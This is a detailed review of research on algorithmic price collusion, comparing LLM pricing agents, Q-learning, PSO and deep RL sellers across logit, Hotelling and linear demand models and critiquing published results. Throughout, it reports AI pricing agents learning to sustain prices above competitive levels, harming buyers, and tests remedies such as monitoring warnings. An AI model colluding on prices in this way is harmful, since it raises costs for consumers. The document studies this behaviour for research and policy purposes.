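Language models remove the objection that learning takes too long, but the evidence that punishment sustains their prices is much thinner than for Q-learning.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeats the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt, and finds lower prices than with GPT-4. With the profit prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash price. The prompt's wording therefore affected prices for both models, but only GPT-4 priced above the Nash level with both prompts. Unlike with GPT-4, higher prices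 did not coincide with stronger reactions to the rival, because DeepSeek responded more to its rival's last price with the undercutting prompt.

The same paper tests three remedies, with seven runs for each prompt. The first warns the model in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market. The second subtracts expected damages from a seller's profit, and these damages grow as the seller keeps charging more than the Nash price. The model receives only the reduced profit, not the rule used to calculate it. The third adds another seller that sets random prices around the original Nash price. The table shows the average price gain.

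| Remedy | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The figures for the third seller use a lower Nash price of about 1.38 to account for the extra competition. Expected damages brought prices closest to the competitive level, but a regulator would need to know the Nash price to calculate them. The ranking is tentative because there were so few runs.

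#### What the model sees

Bichler and colleagues varied the information language models received in the logit market. With the full price history, prices were close to monopoly level. They stayed high when the model had to choose from 21 prices, or to give a probability for each price instead of naming one. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices much more. Each variant had only five runs and results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

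In most of the paper's other experiments, the products are identical and the cheaper seller makes all the sales. Models that were given the full history and set a price every period still kept prices high there, though less so than in the logit market. Models that were given only summaries and updated their price probabilities every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price.

In some mixed pairs, a model with the full history kept its price high while its rival, which could not see that price, learned to charge slightly less. The first model sometimes cut its price briefly to win back sales. Prices stayed above cost without settling, so a test that checks only for a stable price could miss the pattern.

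The type of rival also mattered. One model played against a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. The model matched the rule's price from the third period onwards, and because a tie counted as a sale, both reached the highest allowed price by period 21. A similar model did badly against an algorithm that used its rival's prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. The algorithm stayed just below the model's high price and took 71 percent of total profit, until the model abandoned that price after about 200 periods. These are single illustrative runs, but they show that a language model's high prices can depend on a rival that does not undercut them.

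### Has the model already read about this market?

A Q-learning seller starts with only the market information its programmer puts into the Q-table. A language model's training data may include the 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues, with its demand formula, its parameter values and its conclusion that algorithms learn to keep prices high, so leaving the formula out of the prompt does not guarantee that the model has no prior information about the market.

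Fish and colleagues acknowledge that public documents about competition law, including their own paper, might influence how models set prices, but they do not test this. Their June 2023 version of GPT-4 predates the paper's first draft, so its training data could have covered the market but not their experiment. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared after the paper, which prints the prompts in full. Both set lower prices than GPT-4 did with the profit prompt. This gives no sign that training on accounts of the experiment raises prices, although the models differ in many other ways.

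Some features of the experiments make simple recall less likely. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10, so a model that reproduced a memorized monopoly price of 1.925 would be wrong in two-thirds of the runs. In the DeepSeek experiment, prices adjusted for this scaling did not differ significantly between the three scales. This test is weak because it had only seven runs per scale and prompt, and a capable model could also rescale a memorized price. Fish and colleagues also raised one product's quality from 2 to 2.75, which changes both benchmarks, and prices remained supracompetitive.

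The high prices with identical products also suggest that a model need not recognise this particular calibration to set high prices. It may still have learned from textbooks and business advice that price wars are bad for profits. Human managers have read such advice too, and a firm that uses a language model for pricing would get that knowledge with the software. But a language-model run may then test whether sellers apply what they learned in training, rather than whether they can discover high prices by trial and error, as a Q-learning run does. An experimenter could separate recall of the published market from general knowledge by drawing new demand parameters at random for each run and comparing the resulting price gains with those in the standard market.

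## The same algorithms in all three markets

If an algorithm charges high prices in a logit market but not in a linear one, results obtained with logit demand may not hold for other kinds of product. Two research teams have run the same algorithms with logit, Hotelling and linear demand to see whether this happens. The algorithms' scores are hard to compare across the three markets, which differ in much more than the shape of demand. The table lists each market's benchmarks at its usual parameter values.

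| | Logit | Hotelling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash price | 1.473 | 1.00 | 0.429 |
| Monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.25 | 0.500 |
| Extra profit from full collusion | 51% | 25% | 2% |
| Extra profit from undercutting the monopoly price | 22% | 1% | 2% |
| Critical discount factor | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Diversion ratio at the Nash price | 0.89 | 1 | 0.25 |

A discount factor of 0.95 is high enough to sustain the monopoly price in every column, but the extra profit from collusion ranges from 50% to almost nothing. Collusion adds so little profit in the linear market because the substitutability d is only 0.25, not because demand is linear.

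### What a score of 0.5 means

Price gain and profit gain both use a scale from 0 to 1 in every market, but the relationship between them differs by market. The next table shows the profit gain when both sellers charge the same constant price.

| Price gain | Profit gain, logit | Profit gain, Hotelling | Profit gain, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
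| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

On the Hotelling line everyone keeps buying until the price reaches the monopoly level, so profit rises in step with price. In the other two markets some buyers leave as prices rise, and profit flattens out near its peak. For linear demand the relation is exact at any value of d:

profit gain = 1 − (1 − price gain)².

Sellers who get halfway to the monopoly price therefore collect three-quarters of the available profit gain in a linear market but only half in a Hotelling market. A profit gain of 0.10 means profits about 5 percent above the Nash level in the logit market, 2.5 percent in the Hotelling market and 0.2 percent in the linear market.

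Sellers who pick prices at random score above zero on both price gain and profit gain. If their price grid is centred midway between the two benchmarks, their price gain is 0.5 in every market. If the grid also has 15 prices and extends beyond each benchmark by 15 percent of the distance between them, their profit gain is about 0.46 in the logit and Hotelling markets and 0.54 in the linear one. These profit gains are lower than constant prices with the same price gain would produce, because random prices vary over time and usually differ between the two sellers.

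### Particle swarm optimisation against Q-learning

In their 2022 study, Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas compared Q-learning with particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which searches for a good price with a small group of candidate prices called particles. In each period the program works out what every candidate would earn against the rival's current price. It records the best price that each candidate has visited and the best price that any of them has found, then moves each candidate by a step:

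new step = w × old step + 1.75 × r₁ × (own best − price) + 1.75 × r₂ × (group best − price).

The inertia weight w keeps a candidate moving in its old direction. This weight shrinks over time, which narrows the search. The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random draws between 0 and 1.

Suppose a candidate in the logit market is at 1.80 and its last step was −0.05. Its own best price is 1.75, the group's best is 1.60, w is 0.9, and the draws are 0.5 and 0.4. The new step is −0.045 − 0.044 − 0.140 = −0.229, which takes the candidate to about 1.57. The seller charges the group's best price.

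PSO has no discount factor and does not respond to past prices. It scores each candidate price by one period's profit, holding the rival's price fixed, so it searches for the best immediate reply. Two sellers using PSO should therefore move towards the Nash price. PSO also gets more information than Q-learning because it evaluates five or ten candidate prices per period, while Q-learning learns only from the price it charged. A real firm could evaluate that many prices only if it had a demand estimate or could test them on customers.

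Koirala and Laine (2024), in *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market*, summarise the 2022 comparison as showing that PSO priced more competitively than Q-learning across the three demand models. The ranking of profits can depend on which algorithms compete. In their later platform study, Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas found that a Q-learning platform facing a PSO platform earned 0.82 on average, while its rival earned 0.65. But two PSO platforms earned 0.82 each, and two Q-learning platforms earned 0.68 each. Those platforms had no memory of past prices and served two groups of users, so the figures are for a different market from the three compared here.

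### Four algorithms after 10,000 periods

In December 2025, Sravon and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same parameter values and added two methods that use neural networks. Double DQN is a deep Q-network in which one network selects the next price that looks best and a second estimates its value, which reduces overestimation of prices that did well by luck. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an actor-critic method like the one Frick tested, but its actor outputs a single price, and the program adds random noise to that price to explore others.

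Each run lasted 10,000 periods, and the scores are averages over the last 1,000. The table gives price gain first and profit gain second for two sellers using the same algorithm. The last row shows the scores for random choice calculated above.

| | Logit | Hotelling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.49, 0.04 |
| Double DQN | 0.41, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.42 | 0.54, 0.05 |
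| DDPG | 0.56, 0.46 | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.12 |
| PSO | 0.22, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| Random choice | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.54 |

Sravon and colleagues conclude that the three learning algorithms often sustain supracompetitive prices when demand is stable, and that DDPG is the most prone to collude. They use "collusion" to mean high scores, which cannot show whether sellers punish price cuts. The last row gives a more basic reason for doubt, because the Q-learning sellers scored almost exactly the same as random choice on the Hotelling line and lower than random choice in the logit market.

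#### Too little time to learn

Random choice is a large part of what the scores measure. With the printed exploration setting, Q-learning sellers pick a random price in about 24 percent of the scored periods, and still do so about 22 percent of the time at the end of the run. If the random choices average a price gain of 0.5, the non-random choices in the logit market must average a gain of about 0.32.

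The non-random choices are also based on little experience. Over a run, each seller makes about 5,200 random choices for a table with 3,375 cells, or fewer than two per cell. In their 2018 working paper, Calvano and colleagues described four or five visits per cell as barely enough for decent learning.

The Q-tables in this experiment start at zero, far below the true long-run profits. Even if a seller keeps charging the same price in the same state, each visit closes only 0.75 percent of the remaining gap, so an entry needs 92 visits to get halfway to its final value. Sellers visit each of the 225 states about 44 times per run on average. The first price a seller tries in a state can therefore end up with the highest estimate because the seller keeps repeating it, even if another price would earn more.

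This should matter most where the choice of price has little effect on profit. If the rival charges the middle price on the grid, a seller that charges the top price instead of its best reply loses 41 percent of its profit in the logit market, but only about 4 percent in the Hotelling market and 3 percent in the linear market. Q-learning's price gains fit this pattern, since they are close to the 0.5 expected from random pricing in the Hotelling and linear markets and lower in the logit market.

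Unfinished exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because Double DQN had similar scores. Its share of random choices falls by 0.5 percent at each step to a minimum of 1 percent, which it reaches after about 920 periods if the program takes one step per period.

#### Price ranges that fit one market better than another

PSO and DDPG can charge any price from 0 to 2 in all three markets instead of choosing from the price grid. DDPG's actor produces prices on either side of the midpoint, 1, which is the production cost in the logit market and the Nash price in the Hotelling market. In the linear market, 1 is twice the monopoly price and corresponds to a price gain of 8. DDPG's low price gain there may reflect how far its prices had to fall, or how little it could learn from prices at which nobody buys.

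On the Hotelling line, the same range includes prices above 1.25, where the printed demand formula overstates profits because it doesn't let buyers decline to buy. The average prices are well below that level, so this omission may not have affected the scores much, but any run with very high prices would raise the average profit gain when it should lower it. The omission can distort the results of the two grid algorithms less, because their highest price is only about 1.29.

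PSO's results are easier to explain. Its price gains of 0.22, 0.25 and 0.05 are each roughly half the slope of a seller's best reply in the same market (0.42, 0.50 and 0.125). PSO keeps its best recorded price until a candidate beats the recorded profit, and that record may date from a time when the rival charged more. The seller would then be replying to an outdated rival price, and this error would raise its own price most where the best reply is most sensitive to the rival's price. The pattern is only suggestive, but if this explanation is right, the differences between PSO's gains are a real effect of the market.

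### A linear result that does not add up

In the linear market, the table shows a price gain of 0.49 for Q-learning but a profit gain of only 0.04. Sravon and colleagues infer that the higher prices hurt buyers and earned sellers almost nothing extra. They attribute this to highly elastic linear demand, under which a price increase drives away many customers.

The demand formula does not support that explanation. Demand at the Nash price is less elastic in the linear market, where a seller that raises its price by 1 percent loses about 1 percent of its sales, compared with about 3.1 percent in the logit market. If both sellers in the linear market charge a constant price 49 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, their profit gain should be 0.74.

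Price variation lowers this figure, but not by nearly enough. In the logit market, constant prices at Q-learning's average would give a profit gain of 0.54 instead of the reported 0.36. Prices with about 70 percent of the variance of randomly chosen prices would explain the difference. The same amount of variation would lower the Hotelling figure from 0.48 to 0.45, close to the reported 0.44. In the linear market, it would lower the figure only from 0.74 to about 0.59.

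On a grid that extends 15 percent beyond the benchmarks, 0.04 is about the lowest possible profit gain for an average price gain of 0.49. It would require one seller to charge the lowest price on the grid and the other the highest in almost every period. For Double DQN, with a price gain of 0.54, the minimum is about 0.10, so the reported profit gain of 0.05 is impossible.

The price grid itself may have been different. The printed formula for its highest price contains what looks like a stray plus sign. Taken literally, the formula gives a top price of 0.72 in the linear market, far above the monopoly price of 0.50. Random choices would then have an average price gain of nearly 2, so exploration in 24 percent of periods would by itself add about 0.47 to the overall price gain. Q-learning sellers could be charging the Nash price in the other periods. But prices that vary so widely would produce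 a profit gain of around −0.7, so this reading doesn't reproduce both numbers either.

These calculations use only the published equations and settings, so they cannot identify the cause, which may be a misprint or an error in the program or the scoring. Until someone reruns the code, the low profit gain is poor evidence that linear demand separates prices from profits.

The tiny denominator also exaggerates other scores in the linear market. DDPG had a profit gain of −13.45 against Double DQN, which Sravon and colleagues describe as a substantial loss from mutual destabilisation. Since full collusion adds only 0.0041 to a seller's profit, the score means that DDPG earned about 28 percent less than the Nash profit. Double DQN's score of −0.82 means that it earned less than 2 percent below the Nash profit. Sravon and colleagues make a similar mistake in the logit market, where they take profit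 gains of 0.71 for Q-learning and 0.28 for PSO to mean that Q-learning earned more than twice as much. The difference in profit is 19 percent.

### Demand shocks

Sravon and colleagues also made demand fluctuate. Each seller has its own demand shock, which equals a fraction of its previous value plus a new random draw, so high or low demand can persist. The sellers do not observe the shocks. In the strongest of the three regimes, 90 percent of each shock carries over into the next period, and the shocks have a long-run standard deviation of about 0.69. The table gives price gain and profit gain in that regime.

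| | Logit | Hotelling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.92, −2.99 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.53, 1.31 |
| Double DQN | −0.86, −2.81 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.64, 1.35 |
| DDPG | −0.94, −3.53 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.64, 1.34 |
| PSO | −1.23, −3.46 | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.05, 1.11 |

Sravon and colleagues conclude that the market, more than the algorithm, determines how sellers cope with volatility. The scores differ sharply across the columns, but much of the difference comes from the benchmarks and how the shocks enter the formulas.

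In the logit market, the sellers barely changed their prices. Q-learning charged 1.63 on average without shocks and 1.66 with the strongest ones. The Nash price rose from 1.47 to 1.91, because large independent shocks make sales depend more on luck and less on price, which favours higher prices. The price gain of −0.92 means that prices were 13 percent below the competitive level, not 92 percent as stated in the paper, because the score measures the distance from the Nash price as a share of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

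The sellers had little room to follow the benchmark because the price grid still used the values without shocks. The grid ended at about 1.99, while the reported scores imply a new monopoly price of nearly 2.2. Buyers benefited from this mismatch. With Q-learning sellers, consumer surplus was 21 percent below its Nash level when there were no shocks and 62 percent above it in the strongest regime. Sravon and colleagues rightly warn that this gain is accidental and might disappear with sellers that adapt better.

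The Hotelling market looks very stable under the shocks, which the paper attributes to spatial differentiation protecting sellers. A simpler explanation is that buyers can't choose to buy nothing. The shocks change how much buyers value each product, but in the printed formula only the difference between the two valuations matters. These differences average out over time, so they change neither the best price nor average profit. Shocks would matter more if buyers could stay out. Everyone buys at the Nash price only if valuations are at least 1.5, and in the strongest regime a product's valuation would fall below that about 36 percent of the time.

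In the linear market, every algorithm scored a profit gain above 1, including PSO, whose prices stayed close to the Nash level. Such a score normally means profits beyond full collusion, but here a profit only 2.3 percent above the Nash level is enough, because full collusion raises profit by only 2 percent. Sravon and colleagues suggest that shocks weakened competition. But PSO's price gain was 0.05 with and without shocks, and its profit gain rose by about 2.2 to 2.3 times the variance of the shocks in all three regimes. This looks more like an arithmetic effect of volatility on average profit than a change in how the sellers compete.

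PSO had the lowest price gain in all twelve combinations of market and shock regime. This one finding holds despite all of these problems, and it agrees with the earlier comparison by Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas.

### Linear demand with longer training

In a 2018 working paper, Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning with linear demand as a check. They ran each of 1,000 sessions until neither seller's strategy had changed for 25,000 periods. At several levels of product differentiation, the average profit gain was between 75 and 80 percent. After a forced price cut, prices fell and recovered in almost the same way as with logit demand.

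With linear demand, a profit gain of 75 to 80 percent requires prices at least 50 to 55 percent of the way to the monopoly level. Q-learning's price gain of 0.49 in the study by Sravon and colleagues is only slightly lower, so the two studies differ mainly in profit, the figure that doesn't fit the published demand formula. However, similar average prices need not come from similar behaviour. The sellers in the working paper had settled strategies and reacted to price cuts, whereas those in the later study were still choosing prices at random in a quarter of the periods that counted.

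The working paper also suggests that algorithms can reach a high profit gain even when collusion adds little profit. Its logit baseline used an outside good of quality 1 and a μ of 0.5, instead of the 0 and 0.25 that later became standard. With the working paper's values, the Nash price is 1.61, the monopoly price is 1.73, and full collusion raises profit by only 2 percent. The diversion ratio is 0.23 and the critical discount factor is 0.48. These benchmarks are much closer to those of the linear market with d = 0.25 than to those of the standard logit market, yet profit gain averaged 80 percent.

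Changing μ should not affect profit gain in this baseline. Profit gain depends on the ratio described in the second section, whose numerator here is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the ratio is zero at any μ. Calvano and colleagues saw no significant change in profit gain when they lowered μ from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.1. They took this as consistent with economic theory, but it is less informative than it seems, since the baseline itself predicts no change. The published version of their paper used an outside good of quality 0 and did find a small effect.

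### The same demand, different algorithms

Other studies vary both the algorithm and the demand model, but don't include a Hotelling market. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares tabular Q-learning with deep Q-networks and PPO in a logit market and in two markets with identical products, where the cheaper seller takes all the buyers. In one of those two, each seller can produce only a limited amount.

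Q-learning tended to produce the highest and most dispersed prices. Its results depended on what information the sellers received, and a seller with a higher learning rate than its rival consistently earned more. The two neural-network methods, deep Q-networks and PPO, generally ended closer to the Nash price. When they faced Q-learning sellers that had already finished training, they soon earned more than them. Prices were less likely to stay high when a deep Q-network faced PPO than when both sellers used the same method.

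The markets in this study are less varied than their names suggest. In most models with limited capacity, buyers whom the cheaper seller cannot serve turn to the other one, which softens competition and lifts prices above cost. In Deng and colleagues' formula, the more expensive seller sells nothing even when buyers are left over, so the Nash price stays at cost. Each seller can also produce more than half of the largest possible demand. At the monopoly price of 0.5, buyers want only half of that maximum, so either seller could serve them all and the capacity limit does not reduce the incentive to undercut.

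Results for deep Q-networks vary widely even under the same demand model. In logit markets, Dawid and colleagues found a profit gain of 96 percent after 500,000 periods, Sravon and colleagues found 42 percent for double deep Q-networks after 10,000, and Deng and colleagues found prices close to the Nash level. The PPO results described in the previous section differ just as widely. Differences in network design, exploration and training time can evidently matter more than the choice between two textbook demand curves.

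*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* provides the clearest evidence that an algorithm can behave the same way under different demand models. It tests, under all-or-nothing, linear and logit demand, simple algorithms that learn from their own profits and keep no record of the rival's past prices. Exp3, Thompson sampling (which picks each price with the estimated probability that it is the best) and a rule that usually picks the best price so far all settled at the Nash price. Two sellers using the same version of UCB charged more than the Nash price. These results were the same in all three demand models, with equal and unequal sellers. Two sellers using different algorithms quickly reached the Nash price, and UCB's prices fell substantially with more than three sellers.

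The paper also proves part of this result for algorithms it calls mean-based, which almost never charge a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than that of another price. The proof uses repeated elimination, as Nisan and Zerah's does, but removes every price that no belief about the rival would make a best reply.

This can work quickly, as in the linear market with d = 0.25. A seller's best reply there is 0.375 plus an eighth of the rival's price. If the rival might charge anything from 0 to 1, only prices from 0.375 to 0.5 can be best replies. If the rival reasons in the same way and stays within that range, the seller's range shrinks to between 0.422 and 0.438, and after another round to between 0.428 and 0.430. The Nash price is 0.4286.

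On the Hotelling line, the best reply moves by half of any change in the rival's price, so each round would halve the range instead of dividing it by eight. The elimination would take longer but give the same result, apart from a few neighbouring prices that may survive on a coarse grid. For mean-based sellers, the three demand models therefore differ mainly in how much each round narrows the range of sensible prices.

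Firms also seem to choose algorithms for similar reasons in more than one market. In *Strategic Choice of Price-Setting Algorithms*, Buchali, Grüb and colleagues (2023) let firms choose between Q-learning and simpler pricing rules. Both firms choosing Q-learning was not an equilibrium, because rules such as promising to match a rival's lower price earned more. Sanchez-Cartas and Katsamakas report that price matching could be an equilibrium choice with both linear and logit demand.

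### Separating the formula from the calibration

The effect of the training procedure is clearest for Q-learning in the standard logit market. Profit gain was 36 percent in the runs by Sravon and colleagues and 85 percent in the published experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Both used the same demand, learning rate, discount factor and number of prices. They differed in how long the sellers trained, how quickly they stopped exploring, what their tables contained at the start and, slightly, in their price grids. The gap between these two results is larger than the gap between Q-learning's logit and Hotelling scores, so a comparison across markets means little until the sellers have finished learning in each.

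The market can change the outcome even when the algorithm's settings stay the same. Koirala and Laine trained PPO in a simulated taxi market where two platforms set both fares and drivers' pay. With the same settings, the platforms reached either competitive or collusive outcomes, depending on features such as how quickly passengers and drivers responded to new prices. Such a difference could come from the market's structure or from its parameter values.

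Researchers can choose parameters that make collusion equally rewarding in the three textbook duopolies. A Hotelling market with a valuation of 2 and a linear market with d = 0.73 come close to the standard logit market in this respect.

| | Standard logit | Hotelling, valuation 2 | Linear, d = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from full collusion | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Extra profit from undercutting the monopoly price | 22% | 4% | 49% |
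| Critical discount factor | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Diversion ratio at the Nash price | 0.89 | 1 | 0.73 |

The large differences in reward disappear, so they came from the calibration. The temptation to undercut still differs by a factor of twelve because of the shape of demand. Raising the Hotelling valuation to 3 would bring the temptation up to the logit level of 22 percent, but full collusion would then raise profit by 150 percent. With linear demand, the reward and the temptation are equal at every d up to 0.73, so an experimenter cannot raise one without the other in that range.

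If learning algorithms respond to the gain from undercutting, fully trained sellers should sustain high prices most easily in the matched Hotelling market and least easily in the linear one. If their scores were similar across the three markets, the choice of demand formula would matter less than the training procedure, as the 2018 check with linear demand suggests.

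## What the three models can and cannot show about real pricing software

Matching the three textbook markets makes comparisons between them fairer, but it does not make them resemble the market for flights or petrol. Anyone who applies a simulated result to real pricing software assumes that real demand behaves roughly like the formula, that sellers see each other's prices, that conditions stay stable long enough for the software to learn, and that competing firms use comparable algorithms. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions in further simulations. The simple duopoly often overstates how far algorithms raise prices, and in one case it gets the direction of the effect wrong.

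### Demand that depends on more than two prices

#### Limited seats

An airline has a fixed number of seats to sell before departure. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) adds this limit to the standard logit market. Two airlines sell tickets for the same route over 20 periods, with 1,000 potential buyers in each. Each has 8,800 seats but would need about 9,400 to meet demand at 1.473, the Nash price without a seat limit. An airline that cannot serve many extra customers gains little by undercutting, so the competitive price rises to 1.693. The monopoly price stays at 1.925 because each airline sells about 7,300 seats at that price, which is within the limit.

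An analyst who overlooked the seat limit would compare prices with the ordinary logit benchmarks and calculate a price gain of 0.49 for two fully competitive airlines.

Friedrich and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks and pairs of PPO sellers to sell one flight after another. They measured collusion with a version of profit gain that is lower when profits are unequal. PPO reached 0.43 over 1,000 flights and the deep Q-networks 0.23 over 50,000, both lower than in earlier studies of the standard duopoly. Neither score is high for this price grid, since sellers who picked prices at random would score close to 0.5. The movement of prices during training is better evidence that the sellers learned to keep prices up. Prices first fell to the competitive level, then rose together as exploration faded.

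In theory, sellers who treat each flight separately should not collude. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period before departure, so both sellers compete then, whatever happened earlier. Since they will compete in the last period anyway, a price cut in the period before it cannot be punished either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first day of sales. The deep Q-networks raised prices early on and behaved as the theory predicts only shortly before departure, when they cut them.

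When Friedrich and colleagues forced one of these sellers to cut its price earlier, its rival hardly reacted. The first seller broke even on the cut over the whole flight, and its rival lost 0.2 percent of its profit, so any punishment was weak. Someone who relied on the simple duopoly would expect more collusion than this market produces and, with the wrong benchmarks, would also measure more than there is.

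#### Platforms with two groups of users

A taxi platform sets a fare for passengers and a rate of pay for drivers. In Koirala and Laine's model, drivers choose a platform after seeing both, and passengers then choose between the platforms and public transport. Under full competition, the fare equals the driver's pay and the platforms earn nothing. The platforms can collude on both prices or only to keep drivers' pay low. Koirala and Laine expect collusion on pay alone, because it is more profitable, more stable and less suspicious. A test market with one price per seller would not show this harm, because it includes only what buyers pay.

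The competitive benchmark also changes when competing platforms serve two groups of users, such as riders and drivers. In Mark Armstrong's model, each group is spread along a Hotelling line, and every user values the presence of the other group at α. The competitive price is c + t − α, because a platform that attracts more riders also becomes more attractive to drivers. With c = 0, t = 1 and α = 0.5, the competitive price is 0.50, compared with 1.00 in the ordinary Hotelling model. Two platforms that charged 0.90 would look competitive by the ordinary benchmark, although their price would be almost twice the competitive one. If each group disliked the presence of the other, α would be negative, and competitive prices would look collusive by the ordinary benchmark.

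#### Buyers sorted by data

Online sellers can also charge different buyers different prices. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, cite a January 2025 finding by the US Federal Trade Commission that at least 250 sellers set prices based on a buyer's location or browsing history.

In one simulation, two Q-learning sellers offer identical products to buyers who arrive one at a time. Each seller sees a label that places the buyer in a segment, and sets a price for that segment without remembering past prices. In the simplest version, every buyer is willing to pay up to 12.5, so the labels contain no useful information. The sellers still used them to divide the market. With two or more segments, the two sellers charged different prices in over 86 percent of segments, and most of the high prices were in those segments.

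The division comes from how Q-learning updates its table. A seller adds the best value it has recorded for the next buyer's segment to its current profit. High profits in the segments a seller controls therefore also raise its estimates in the segments where it sells nothing, which gives it less reason to try a lower price there.

Sorting buyers into more segments made high prices rarer. With a single segment, 77 percent of runs ended with a price of at least half of what buyers would pay. With 16 segments, 19 percent of segments had such prices. When buyers differed in how much they would pay and there were at least four segments, high prices were concentrated among those who would pay most.

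A duopoly model with one price for everyone would therefore overstate the average price increase and hide which buyers bear it. Xu and colleagues call these outcomes collusion, but the sellers in the main experiment have no memory and so cannot punish a rival. Adding one period of memory did not change the main findings. The mechanism also depends on Q-learning's failure to account for the fact that the price charged to one buyer has no effect on who arrives next. Software that did account for this might not divide the market in the same way.

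#### Sellers who also bid for advertising

On Amazon, sellers bid for sponsored positions at the top of the search results. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) adds such an auction to the standard logit market. A fraction θ of buyers look only at the sponsored product, and the rest compare both products. Each Q-learning seller picks one of 15 prices and one of 10 bids, based on both sellers' last prices and its own last bid. Zhao and Berman ran 1,000 simulations for each value of θ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

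When all buyers compare both products, prices average 1.70, about 60 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and profit gain is about 80 percent.

As more buyers look only at the sponsored product, the sponsored position becomes more valuable, so competing sellers bid more for it and pass the cost on to buyers. The competitive price rises from 1.47 to about 2.1. Colluding sellers would both bid almost nothing, since each would still win the position half the time. The price that maximises their joint profit falls from 1.925 to about 1.80, because buyers who see only one product are more likely to buy nothing. Above some value of θ, fully colluding sellers therefore charge less than competing sellers.

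At high values of θ, the algorithms learned to bid less than competitive sellers and to charge lower prices, while earning 30 to 40 percent of the extra profit available from full collusion. The simple duopoly model would have predicted harm to buyers, but they gained. That gain is relative to a market in which sellers spend heavily on advertising. If every buyer looked only at the sponsored product and the sponsored position were free, competing sellers would charge about 1.80, so the algorithms undo only part of the price increase that advertising causes.

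Zhao and Berman prove that the two benchmarks cross. They expect other learning algorithms to produce prices between the benchmarks, but the proof does not guarantee this. In the standard logit market, language models have set prices above the monopoly price under one prompt and below the Nash price under another.

### What sellers can see

A seller can punish a rival's price cut only if it can detect the cut, which is usually easy when prices are posted. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion: Economic research and policy implications* (Assad, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 European Commission inquiry in which most online retailers said they tracked competitors' prices. Two-thirds of those retailers used software that adjusted their own prices in response.

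Personal discounts and advertising bids are harder to observe. In Zhao and Berman's main experiment, sellers could not see each other's bids. When they could, the outcome was only slightly more collusive.

Hiding rivals' actions from pricing algorithms does not necessarily restore competition. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) describes an experiment by Calvano and co-authors in which Q-learning sellers set quantities while random demand hid their rivals' choices. The sellers still learned to collude, with temporary price wars after unexpectedly low prices. In Hansen and colleagues' study, sellers reached the monopoly price without seeing their rival's price, because they made the same mistake about demand. In Siegieda's experiment, by contrast, most runs ended at a competitive price when one seller could not see the other's price.

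The simple duopoly therefore has no consistent bias on this point. If sellers cannot see each other's prices, high prices are less likely to come from punishment, but they may still arise for another reason.

### Demand and costs that change

Hotels and airlines forecast demand before they set prices. In theory, this makes collusion harder to sustain when demand is high, because undercutting then earns more while the later punishment costs only the usual amount. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that moderately patient sellers may therefore have to charge less in a boom than in a slump.

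Ye tested this with two Q-learning sellers of identical products. Demand is low or high with equal probability, and both sellers see which it is before choosing one of 11 prices from 0 to 5. They remember last period's prices but not last period's demand. Ye ran 1,000 simulations for each discount factor from 0.60 to 0.99. The table gives average prices for the most common pattern at two discount factors, and compares them with separate runs in which demand never changed.

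| | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Discount factor 0.76, constant demand | 0.76 | 1.77 |
| Discount factor 0.76, changing demand | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| Discount factor 0.96, constant demand | 2.15 | 3.09 |
| Discount factor 0.96, changing demand | 2.66 | 2.66 |

At a discount factor of 0.76, the runs with constant demand suggest that sellers charge more when demand is high. But in about half of the runs with varying demand, sellers charged less when demand was high. The sellers in those runs earned 40 percent of the monopoly profit, compared with 53 percent under constant demand, so the constant-demand test would have overstated their profits as well. A competition authority looking for unusually high prices during booms would have missed these sellers.

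The result only partly matches Rotemberg and Saloner's theory. By Ye's calculation, the theory predicts lower prices in booms only for discount factors below 0.583. The sellers charged lower prices in booms most often at discount factors between about 0.70 and 0.85, where in theory they could sustain higher prices in booms. Price cuts were also profitable about 55 percent of the time, so the threat of punishment does not explain the pattern well.

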